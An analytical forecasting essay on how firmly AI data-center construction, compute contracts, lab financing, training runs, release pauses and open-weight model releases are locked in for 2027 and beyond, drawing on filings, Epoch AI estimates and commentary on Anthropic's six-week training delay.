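The same method gives a rough estimate of American openings in 2027. About 37 GW was due that year, and as of August 4 developers had not begun clearing land for about 20 GW of it, according to Business Report. SynMax data from ten days later put the uncleared part at about 14 GW, or 39% of the total. If 80% of the capacity on cleared land and 5% of the rest open in 2027, the total will be about 15 GW using the earlier count and 18 GW using the later one.

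SynMax expects projects totaling in the low 20s of gigawatts to open in 2027. That is plausible, because projects delayed from 2026 and projects missing from the list will add to the 2027 total. Goldman Sachs' figure of about 36 GW looks too high, since it would require almost every listed project to open on time or a great many unlisted ones to appear.

The pipeline is a much poorer guide beyond the first year or two, because developers keep adding to it. Brandsaas and colleagues extended their simulations to the end of 2027 using different assumptions about new plans. Investment in the last quarter of 2027 would run at about $357 billion a year if developers announced plans at a quarter of the 2024–2025 pace, and $921 billion if they announced them at twice the 2024–2025 pace. Even the lower figure is about double the simulated rate for late 2025, because construction of projects already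 in planning would continue for a few years.

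## Contracts and the cost of backing out

The best measure of a commitment's strength is its reversal cost, meaning the money, time or standing that would be lost by undoing it. A company that has only announced a data center can drop the plan with some embarrassment, but one that has signed a 15-year lease must keep paying rent or negotiate its way out.

The cost of backing out of a contract depends partly on other buyers. A supplier with a long waiting list can easily resell a canceled order, so it may let the customer go for a small fee. The turbine makers are probably in this position today. If many customers want to leave at once, the same supplier has good reason to enforce every clause.

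### From a pledge to money spent

The table runs roughly from the weakest kind of commitment to the strongest.

| Commitment | What backing out costs | Where it appears in company accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Embarrassment, perhaps a lower share price | Nowhere |
| Letter of intent | Usually little, because the main terms rarely bind | Usually nowhere |
| Option | The price paid for the option | That price, as an asset |
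| Cancellable order | A deposit or fee | Sometimes among purchase obligations |
| Take-or-pay contract | Up to the full minimum payment, whether or not the buyer uses anything | Purchase obligations |
| Signed lease | The remaining rent, less what a new tenant would pay | Leases not yet begun, then a liability on the balance sheet |
| Money already spent | Whatever the owner cannot recover by selling | Capital spending, then property and equipment |

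Purchase obligations are promises to pay for things that a supplier has yet to deliver. They stay off the balance sheet until delivery (Sean, 2026, *Purchase Commitments, Explained*), and the big buyers don't all count them the same way. Sellers report these contracts as remaining performance obligations, or backlog, which is contracted revenue they have not yet earned. American accounting rules generally exclude from backlog any sales that a customer can cancel without a substantial penalty, so a contract's presence there suggests that leaving it would be expensive.

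Many contracts combine several of these types. Meta agreed to rent its Hyperion data center in Louisiana for four years from 2029, with options to stay for up to 20 years, according to 董 in *AI暗雷！美科技巨头表外负债膨胀至3万亿美元，约为年资本开支的5倍*. It also promised to cover bondholders' losses if it left early, so the four-year lease alone understates the cost of leaving. Meta puts its initial lease commitment at about $12.3 billion and records no liability for the guarantee because it thinks a payout is unlikely.

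Very large totals can also be misleading. *No, Big Tech Isn't Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt* (Leung, 2026) reports about $430 billion of debt in the filings of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The $1.65 trillion in the title consisted of $821 billion in leases that had not begun and $829 billion in purchase and construction commitments, some of them lasting 30 years. In August the *Wall Street Journal* counted about $3 trillion of such commitments at nine companies, including both Alphabet and its chip supplier Broadcom. If Alphabet has promised to buy chips from Broadcom, and Broadcom has promised to buy the parts for them, the total counts the parts twice.

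### When to finish a half-built project

Suppose an owner is deciding whether to finish a data center. Let V be its value when complete, R the remaining cost, S what the owner could sell it for now and F the fee for canceling. Finishing yields V − R, and stopping yields S − F, so the owner should finish if

V − R > S − F, or V > R + S − F

If the remaining cost is $3 billion, the resale value $1 billion and the cancellation fee $0.5 billion, the owner should finish if the completed project will be worth more than $3.5 billion, regardless of how much has already been spent.

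Past spending still matters because it has reduced the remaining cost. Suppose a data center costs $10 billion in total, and the owner has spent $7 billion and would recover a net $0.5 billion by stopping. Before construction, the data center had to be worth more than $10 billion to justify starting. Now it needs to be worth only $3.5 billion to justify finishing, which is the remaining $3 billion plus the $0.5 billion the owner would give up. If the owner's estimate of its value falls from $12 billion to $5 billion, a rational owner will regret having started but still finish, because finishing loses $5 billion on the whole project and stopping loses $6.5 billion.

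It would be a sunk-cost fallacy to finish a data center worth only $2 billion to avoid "wasting" the $7 billion. Finishing it would lose $8 billion, $1.5 billion more than stopping.

A higher resale value, by contrast, makes an owner more likely to back out. If the owner could sell the unfinished project for $5 billion instead of $1 billion, the finished project would have to be worth $7.5 billion to justify completing it. An owner is therefore more committed to a half-built hall designed for one tenant than to a warehouse full of chips, which other companies would readily buy. In a slump, resale values fall along with the value of finished projects, so a project doesn't have to be worth as much to justify finishing it.

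A take-or-pay contract can make the fee for backing out as large as the remaining cost. If both are $3 billion, the buyer should go ahead if the result is worth more than the $1 billion resale value. Such a contract also encourages the buyer to use what it gets, because once a company owes the money, running another job on its rented chips costs it almost nothing extra.

The rule applies only if the owner can raise the remaining $3 billion. If lenders refuse, a project worth finishing can stop until somebody with more money buys it. The owner may also be able to pause, which makes sense if waiting costs little and the project's value is very uncertain.

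### OpenAI's agreements and Oracle's backlog

OpenAI's announced spending total has changed repeatedly. In November 2025, chief executive Sam Altman put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, the company told investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that a July presentation for a computing deal put the figure at about $856 billion. These totals cover different periods and perhaps different kinds of spending, so they don't show that OpenAI canceled $800 billion of contracts and then signed another $256 billion.

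Signed contracts are better evidence than plans. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) lists $730.4 billion in signed contracts for OpenAI, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Some of these amounts are only upper limits. OpenAI can cancel part of the $42.4 billion it has committed to CoreWeave and Cerebras, but nobody has disclosed whether it can cancel the other $688 billion. OpenAI also doesn't publish its own accounts, so outsiders can't tell how much it would owe if it backed out.

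Whether OpenAI can pay is a separate question. It expects revenue to grow from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or about 77% a year, but it also expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in over those years. In November it was still adding contracts, including one for 457 MW over six years (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). It was also still finding investors, and reportedly raised $11 billion that month at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

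Oracle is the supplier in OpenAI's largest contract. Oracle (2026) reported a backlog of $664 billion in September, up from $553 billion two quarters earlier. The September backlog is more than seven times the revenue Oracle expects this fiscal year. If Oracle has delivered little of the OpenAI contract so far, OpenAI accounts for up to 45% of the backlog, and much of Oracle's future revenue depends on one customer that is losing money.

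Some of Oracle's AI customers prepay for chips or buy the chips themselves and supply them to Oracle. Verdict reported in June that these arrangements covered $75 billion of hardware. A customer who has prepaid has much more to lose by leaving than one who has only signed a contract.

Oracle must still pay for the rest. It raised $43 billion in debt and $5 billion in equity in its 2026 fiscal year, then sold another $20 billion of shares. In November it said it had secured all the funding for its current round of investment, including money from suppliers, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026). Oracle is therefore less likely to run out of money before the buildings are finished, but OpenAI still has to pay to use them.

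### Nvidia's pledges

In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in installments as OpenAI deployed Nvidia's systems. By early 2026 this had become a $30 billion share purchase, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced investments of $30 billion from Nvidia, $30 billion from SoftBank and $50 billion from Amazon. A forecaster who treated Nvidia's letter as a contract would have overestimated its investment by $70 billion.

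In November 2025, Nvidia pledged to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft pledged up to $5 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. A pledge of "up to" an amount sets only a maximum, so the investors could fulfill theirs with a small investment, whereas Anthropic had committed to a minimum purchase. Amazon later invested $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met certain milestones.

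Nvidia has also made a less visible commitment. Along with Broadcom and other chipmakers, it has helped customers borrow by promising to cover part of the loss if the hardware later sells for too little. 董 puts these guarantees at about $70 billion. They cost the chipmakers nothing while demand is strong but would come due in a slump, when the chipmakers' own sales would also be falling.

### What the cloud companies have to spend

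Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, up from a forecast of roughly $640 billion in January. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that they had already spent more than $515 billion by the end of September. To reach their forecasts, they need to spend another $205–225 billion in the last quarter, about as much as the $210 billion they spent in the third. The 2026 total is therefore nearly settled. Microsoft did lower its forecast by $5 billion in October, but only because suppliers delivered capacity late.

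The forecasts for 2027 are much weaker commitments. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase, but neither has given a figure. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars between them, about 37% more than in 2026. The companies could spend less than that without breaking any promise.

Their contracts limit how far they could cut spending. Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, up from $811 billion three months earlier. It also had $152 billion of leases not yet begun and other obligations. The payments are spread over several years, and some are for energy or for equipment that Alphabet will sell to customers. But if even a fifth of the purchase commitments fell due in 2027, Alphabet would owe $185 billion, nearly as much as its capital budget for 2026. Its spending is therefore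 unlikely to fall sharply next year, though growth on the scale Fitzgerald expects would still depend on new decisions.

### Spending more than comes in

Until recently the cloud companies could pay for their data centers out of the cash their businesses produced. Epoch AI compared capital spending with operating cash flow using the quarterly filings of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. From the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, capital spending grew about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. If both trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash-flow trend at a different date moved the projected date by about a quarter in either direction.

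Advisor Perspectives (2026) puts the actual crossing slightly earlier, in the second quarter. By the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta were each spending more than they took in. Epoch AI's trend had Alphabet reaching that point in early 2027 and Meta the following summer. A single quarter can mislead, and Alphabet's results included a European fine and a large bill for inventory, but cash has clearly become tighter at least as fast as Epoch AI projected.

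None of the five companies is close to insolvency. They remain profitable, partly because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over its working life, and they can borrow or sell shares. Alphabet raised $85 billion in equity, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from cash*. But if the companies need outside money, lenders and shareholders could also slow the build-out. The spending is therefore locked in only if it would continue even after any one of these companies, or investors, decided to cut back.

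### Anthropic's bills and who lends the money

Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, so its commitments are easier to examine than OpenAI's. In November it reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations. About half of that, $451.2 billion, is for leases that it had signed but that had not begun by the end of September. It can terminate some of these leases, and others depend on the landlord getting permits or financing.

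AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable. They include minimum-spending agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, under which Anthropic pays even for computing it doesn't use. It can leave those three agreements if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it.

The first large payments are close. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion for the 12 months from the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, so its spending has to rise to about 1.8 times that rate. The share sale in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) would bring the company $56–63 billion before fees, less than it owes for those 12 months.

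Most of the money must therefore come from customers, who have promised far less. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from contracts that customers can reduce or end with little or no notice. Anthropic's own backlog was only about $10.8 billion in June. Its revenue has grown extremely fast, to $16.28 billion in the first half of the year, but a competitor with a cheaper model could take some of it within weeks, while the compute bills stayed the same.

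So far, lenders have accepted that risk. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt funding an expansion that Anthropic announced when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. The largest part is $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the debt. Broadcom has promised to cover losses on $30 billion of that debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

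Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection, at 8.5% interest instead of the 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Another $15.2 billion will pay for five data centers. Google has promised to cover some of the rent there if Anthropic's landlord, Fluidstack, stops paying the sites' owners. Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. This is good evidence about 2026 and probably 2027, but the lenders made these loans while Anthropic was growing quickly and larger companies were sharing the risk.

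The lenders also release the chip money in about 16 stages as equipment arrives, and expect to have paid out around $24 billion by the summer of 2027. They have committed the full $34.5 billion, but part of it remains a promise to lend until the chips arrive.

### What a funding shock would cancel

Skeptics think the money could run out suddenly. *AI Capex Arms Race*, an essay based on figures through February 2026, compares the build-out to a leveraged buyout, in which investors borrow heavily to buy an asset and rely on its income to repay the debt. Such a purchase fails if the income is too small or arrives too late, or if borrowing becomes more expensive. The Information calls capital, rather than compute, the main bottleneck and puts the investment needed by 2030 at close to $7 trillion. The $50 billion that Epoch AI traced is less than 1% of that, so it can't show that lenders would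 finance the rest.

Much of the risk is concentrated in OpenAI and Anthropic, which account for about 89% of the signed compute contracts that AIStockWire counts. Most of the money goes to Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. A non-cancelable contract stops a customer from leaving just because it has changed its mind, but the supplier still can't collect money that a bankrupt customer doesn't have. If OpenAI could no longer raise money, Oracle would probably renegotiate their $300 billion contract, because it would gain little by enforcing it against a company that couldn't pay.

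A shock would do the most damage to projects that have barely started. In the illustrative 90 GW pipeline used earlier to estimate completions, developers had ordered equipment or begun construction for only 20 GW. If a shock canceled the other 70 GW and half of the 8 GW with equipment on order but no construction, the pipeline would shrink by 82%. But the capacity expected to operate by the end of 2028 would fall by only 46%, from 25 GW to 13.4 GW, because most of the canceled projects were already unlikely to open by then.

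The skeptics are therefore probably right that a shock would cancel much of the pipeline, and Epoch AI is probably right that financing won't stop the capacity due in the next year. Projects under construction have low remaining costs, and their owners have strong reasons to finish. The capacity expected in 2029 and 2030 depends much more on whether investors keep lending. Recent fundraising is only limited evidence that they will, because investors can change their minds faster than companies can build a data center.

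### If the buyer fails

A company's data centers still exist after it fails. If Anthropic stopped paying for its leased TPUs, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange to sell the equipment. At Lake Mariner, one of the five data centers, Google could pay Fluidstack's missed rent and take over its lease. The lenders insisted on terms like these to protect their money, but the terms also make it more likely that somebody will keep using the chips.

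It is therefore safer to predict that these sites will be running in 2028 than that Anthropic will be running them. The same is true of OpenAI's sites, just as fiber-optic cables outlasted many of the telecom companies that laid them. Forecasters can largely ignore who owns the sites when estimating the world's total compute, but not when predicting which company will lead or whose safety rules will apply.

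Changing owners can take time. If a developer goes bankrupt halfway through construction, creditors may argue for months before work resumes, and a new tenant may want different cooling or chips. Suppliers may also never make the chips a failed buyer ordered, unless another buyer wants them.

A new owner who bought a running site cheaply could operate it for far less than it cost the original owner. Electricity is only about a twelfth of a gigawatt site's yearly cost, so even allowing for staff and repairs, the price of computing could fall by more than half before switching off the chips made sense.

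## Models in training, held back and released

A model is much easier to abandon than a half-built data center, which will probably open even if its owner changes plans or goes bankrupt. A developer can stop training a model, keep it private or withdraw it from sale, but once it publishes the weights (the parameters that training produces), nobody can undo the release.

| State of the model | Who can reverse it | How fast | What remains |
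|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | The developer | In one meeting | Chips, data and research |
| In training | The developer, or whoever runs the data center | The same day | The last saved copy |
| Trained but unreleased | The developer | Minutes, if no one has stolen it | Knowledge of how to train another |
| Offered through a company's servers | The developer, its cloud provider or a government | Hours to days | Answers that customers have saved |
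| Published as open weights | Nobody | Never completely | Every downloaded copy |

The weights of many models are never released. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) contrasts open-weight models with Claude and GPT, which customers can use only through a company's servers.

### Stopping a training run

During a training run, the software regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, so that a broken chip doesn't ruin weeks of work. A developer can therefore stop the run at any time and resume later from the last checkpoint, usually losing no more than a few hours of computation.

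Stopping a training run early may still waste a lot of money. A gigawatt data center costs about $700 million a month, so a run that fills one for six months costs $4.2 billion. After five months the developer has spent $3.5 billion and should finish if the last month will add more than $700 million to the model's value, as it would for most models that look promising. But a training run is easier to abandon than a half-built data center, because the developer can give the chips other work the same day.

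Epoch AI found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, based on 38 language models that were among the five largest when they came out. It also calculated that training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better algorithms and chips.

A short calculation gives the same limit. Suppose a model has to be ready on a fixed date and its training lasts L years. A longer run does more computation but has to start earlier, with less efficient methods. If efficiency improves at a continuous rate g, the useful result is proportional to

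L × e^(−gL)

which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that chips do 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. That makes g = ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40, and the best length 0.715 years, or 8.6 months.

If runs keep lengthening at the same rate, they will reach this limit around May 2027, though Epoch AI's 90% interval spans August 2025 to September 2029. Faster algorithmic progress would lower the limit: at sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best length would be 5.7 months, which the trend would have passed in early 2026. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so that growth may slow once runs stop lengthening, unless developers use more chips at once.

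Some models due before September 2027 may not be in training yet, because developers can train an existing model further and many runs are much shorter than the nine-month limit. Claude Fable 5.1 came out 84 days after Claude Fable 5, according to the dates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

### Anthropic's delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies had to slow the growth of capabilities to let risk prevention keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, announced the six-week delay in pretraining, which Anthropic may extend if it is not satisfied with its safety and security by January.

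Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, which delayed some launches. Amodei explained that the company's misuse classifiers, the automatic filters that catch dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models. Anthropic also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

The six-week delay applies to the start of training for one model. The pause on general release applies to a different model and has no fixed end date; it lasts until the classifiers improve. Some news reports confused the two. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), for example, described the six weeks as a delay in releasing a model.

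Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Amodei wants a law requiring a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, for significantly more capable models. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

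Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened that morning, 11 days after a stock market debut that raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that shareholders will force the company to hurry.

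The delay may have slowed Anthropic's work less than it appears. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't easily check whether that was the case.

### Why six weeks may change so little

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Still, if the model is roughly right, the postponement is less than 10% of the training delay.

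The main reason is that Anthropic has continued its research. If algorithms improve threefold a year, six weeks of progress makes training about 13% more efficient. A six-month run then takes about 22 fewer days, so it finishes roughly 20 days late instead of 42. Meanwhile, the company can use the idle chips for experiments, and its researchers can improve models they have already pretrained. This calculation is far simpler than Lifland's model, but it shows how a late start can lead to a much smaller delay at the end.

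The 14-day wait is shorter but could matter more, because models now help to develop their successors. Withholding each new model slows research, and the lost time adds up over several generations. Lifland estimates that keeping the 14-day rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the delays would be about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. The estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

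Six weeks can therefore be a long time in a close race, as Amodei says, and still hardly change when dangerous capabilities arrive, as Lifland says. One company's decision moved the start of a training run by that much, but the arrival of a capability depends on a great deal of other work, most of which went on as before.

Lifland's figure of two to three days does not show that the arrival date is locked in, because it measures the effect of postponing one run while research continues. He wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, which would be a much larger change. Amodei considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, but he wrote that if Anthropic stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop".

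### What unreleased models reveal

A developer can keep a trained model on its own computers indefinitely, or delete it. The main exception is theft, because someone who copies the weights can use or publish them without the developer's permission. Better protection for the weights was one of Anthropic's two main reasons for the delay.

A model that has been trained but held back proves that today's chips and methods can produce its capabilities. A comparable public model is then likely within months, because the owner has paid for the training and wants revenue, and its rivals are usually close behind. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index of capabilities in October, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Claude Fable 5.1. If one of these three companies holds a model back, another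 will probably soon sell something similar.

By the end of 2027, customers will probably be able to use a model at least as capable as those Anthropic was holding back in November 2026. Almost no decision by Anthropic alone would prevent this, but a joint decision by all the leading companies to wait would, as would an effective government ban on releasing such models.

The forecast also leaves out much that customers care about, including the seller, price and date. The public version may refuse whole categories of request that the private one answers. A model can also have large effects without being released, because employees can use it for research. Anthropic's 14-day rule covers internal use for this reason.

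A company that offers a model through its own servers can still withdraw it, raise its price or add new filters. Contracts may require notice, but customers don't have the weights, so they can't keep the model running themselves. They do keep its answers, which other developers can use to train their own models. This practice, called distillation, may spread some of the capability even if the company later withdraws the original.

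### Why open weights cannot be recalled

A model's weights are files, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers without an internet connection or the developer's help. The developer can remove the official download, but it can't find every copy or stop people from sharing theirs. If it discovers a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but users can ignore the update. They can also train the model further, sometimes to remove its safeguards.

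A developer that has announced it will publish a model's weights can still change its mind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has a separate category for models whose developers had promised the weights but not yet published them. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, but did not publish the weights until November 4, and it could have decided against publishing them during those 12 days.

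Kimi K3.1 Pro is now the most capable open-weight model. Raschka compared it with closed models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines many tests into a scale that stays comparable over time. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. Kimi scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights were released. By December 3 the gap was 93 days.

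The gap grew by 29 days in 29 days because no one published a better open-weight model, and it will keep growing until someone does. Measuring it on release day therefore makes open models look more up to date than they are on an average day. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Amazon's Ergo was 175.

Raschka also points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If companies typically test a model for two months before release, the best open-weight model is about five months behind the best model in existence.

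Other ways of measuring give somewhat longer lags. Using data from the evaluation group METR on the length of tasks that models can complete, Mozilla found that the best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones, a lead of about 4.4 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the October lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The leading open-weight model in that comparison was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, because Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet public.

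A model that is months behind the leading ones can still be dangerous. Lee (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

Test scores are an imperfect guide to usefulness. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis warns against judging models from different years with a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period when it was designed. On Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was only about a month further behind at release than Kimi K3. Yet Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

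### Will today's best model be free within a year?

Open-weight models have usually caught up with earlier closed models in well under a year, so today's frontier capability may soon be free to everyone. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index on December 3, 2026, with a score of 368. A testable version of the claim is that someone will publish an open-weight model that scores at least 368 by December 3, 2027.

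The claim would fail if nobody published another model, because the best open score would stay at 337. The models already published guarantee only that the general capability of about September 2026 will remain available, and the other 31 points depend on new decisions.

Those decisions look likely. The best closed score rose by up to 45 points in the six months before December 3. If open models improve only half as fast, they will gain 31 points in about eight months. Each release-day lag Raschka mentions would have to at least double to exceed a year. If developers keep publishing, the probability is perhaps 90%.

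Any one developer could stop releasing open-weight models without changing the overall supply much. Meta released four of the eight open-weight models from 2023 and 2024 in Lambert's timeline, but none of those from 2025 and 2026, and other companies took its place. But developers share a reason to stop. A company that is behind can attract users by giving its model away, but may earn more by selling access once it reaches the frontier.

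The Chinese government is a bigger uncertainty. Chinese companies made nine of the ten releases that Lambert lists between January 2025 and August 2026. If Beijing told them to stop publishing, the claim would depend mostly on Amazon and a few other companies. Ergo was 177 days behind on December 3, so a successor with a similar lag could still reach 368 by the middle of 2027. But Amazon would have to build it and choose to publish it, so 60% would be a more sensible estimate than 90%.

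Open models might also fall further behind if closed companies held back more of their best models, because open-model developers would have fewer strong answers to train on. Nobody outside the companies knows how much this kind of training, called distillation, has improved open models, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

A ban on using open-weight models would affect the claim less than a halt to publication. It could stop law-abiding companies in one country from using a model, but existing copies would remain, and people elsewhere could keep using them. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban this summer and decided against it.

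Developers can also remove harmful material before training, and a model trained on little material about cyberattacks should be worse at them. But hacking draws on ordinary programming skill, which developers have strong reasons to improve, and users can train a published model on the missing material. A claim about free access to frontier capability is therefore more likely to hold for ordinary programming than for hacking, where the lag was already longer.

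### What free access costs

Even when a model's weights are free, running it requires expensive computers. Raschka lists Ergo at 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights take up 1,100 gigabytes, while an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. Running the model therefore takes at least 14 H100s, or in practice two servers with eight each. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, the two servers cost $40 an hour. Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter would halve the number of chips, usually with some loss of quality, but the model would still be far too large for a home computer.

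Most users don't need their own servers, because other companies host open-weight models for them. One host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, which Cloutier and colleagues say is twice the volume that went through OpenAI's service for developers at the end of March. Hosts can enforce rules and block customers, so using a model through them is less private than running it on one's own servers. But if one host stops offering a model, another can offer the same weights.

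Open models are usually cheaper to use than closed ones of similar quality. According to Mozilla, the best open model in September scored only three points below the best closed model on a capability index and cost 60% as much.

Epoch AI's estimates of progress in algorithms and chips together imply that the cost of training a model of a given capability also falls by about three-quarters each year. At that rate, matching a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $25 million next year. More companies will then be able to afford to train models as capable as today's frontier models, including some that publish their weights.

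People who keep running the same published model can't count on costs falling that fast, because they benefit mainly from better chips. If chips do 35% more computing per dollar each year, a task that costs $1 today would cost about 74 cents in a year, though a chip shortage could raise the price of renting them instead. Better software for running the same model might save more. A forecaster who expects the price of a given capability to fall much faster is therefore relying mainly on unreleased models.

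## Whether fixed computing power fixes what AI can do

Most of the chips that will run in 2027 already exist or will come from existing factories, and lead times limit what anyone can add in 2028. This supply settles AI's abilities in those years only if companies use the new chips for research and training, capability rises predictably with compute, and algorithms (the methods that turn computing into a working model) improve at a steady rate.

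### Where the chips go

An AI company divides its chips among answering customers' requests, running experiments and training the models it sells. Suppose half of a company's chips do research and training, and its total stock grows 2.5-fold in a year. If customer demand pushes that share down to 20%, the company has no more computing power for research and training than before. If the company instead raises the share to 80%, it has four times as much from the same chip deliveries.

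Training a finished model can take a small part of a company's total computing power. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get around 40% of that in training. A gigawatt site with 400,000 chips no faster than H100s would therefore finish 10²⁶ operations in about a week. The company's managers decide how to use the site for the rest of the year.

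Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of the company's compute allocation and warns that its measurements would probably change if companies agreed to slow down. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company that had moved chips away from research could move them back, causing a sudden jump in progress.

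### Lower loss and higher capability

The second premise rests on scaling laws, which *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) calls one of the most critical empirical findings in deep learning. As developers increase a model's size, training data and computation, its training loss falls along a power law, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. A developer can fit this line to small models and predict the loss of a large one before paying to train it.

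But loss measures how well a model predicts text, and customers want it to carry out tasks. The next table, from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives pretraining loss for four OpenAI models and their scores on AECI, a capability index that Anthropic uses.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
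| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four, yet o3 beat it by 12 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss can't reflect this stage. Scaling laws therefore make pretraining loss predictable but leave out reinforcement learning, which has recently mattered a great deal to capability.

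### A model in which compute sets the pace

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes the most explicit case for tying capability to compute. It measures capability by time horizon, a statistic from the evaluation group METR. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human professional would need for the software tasks that the model can complete half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the best models' time horizon doubled about every seven months.

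Their model has two parts. First, the time horizon Y depends on the training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms A:

Y = F(A × C)

If what AI can do depends on the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, doubling the efficiency has exactly the same effect as doubling the chips. Algorithms improve through experiments, which need their own compute, E. New ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so a company that kept E constant would make slower and slower progress. If E keeps growing at a steady rate, the efficiency of the algorithms eventually grows at a steady rate too, in proportion to E's growth rate.

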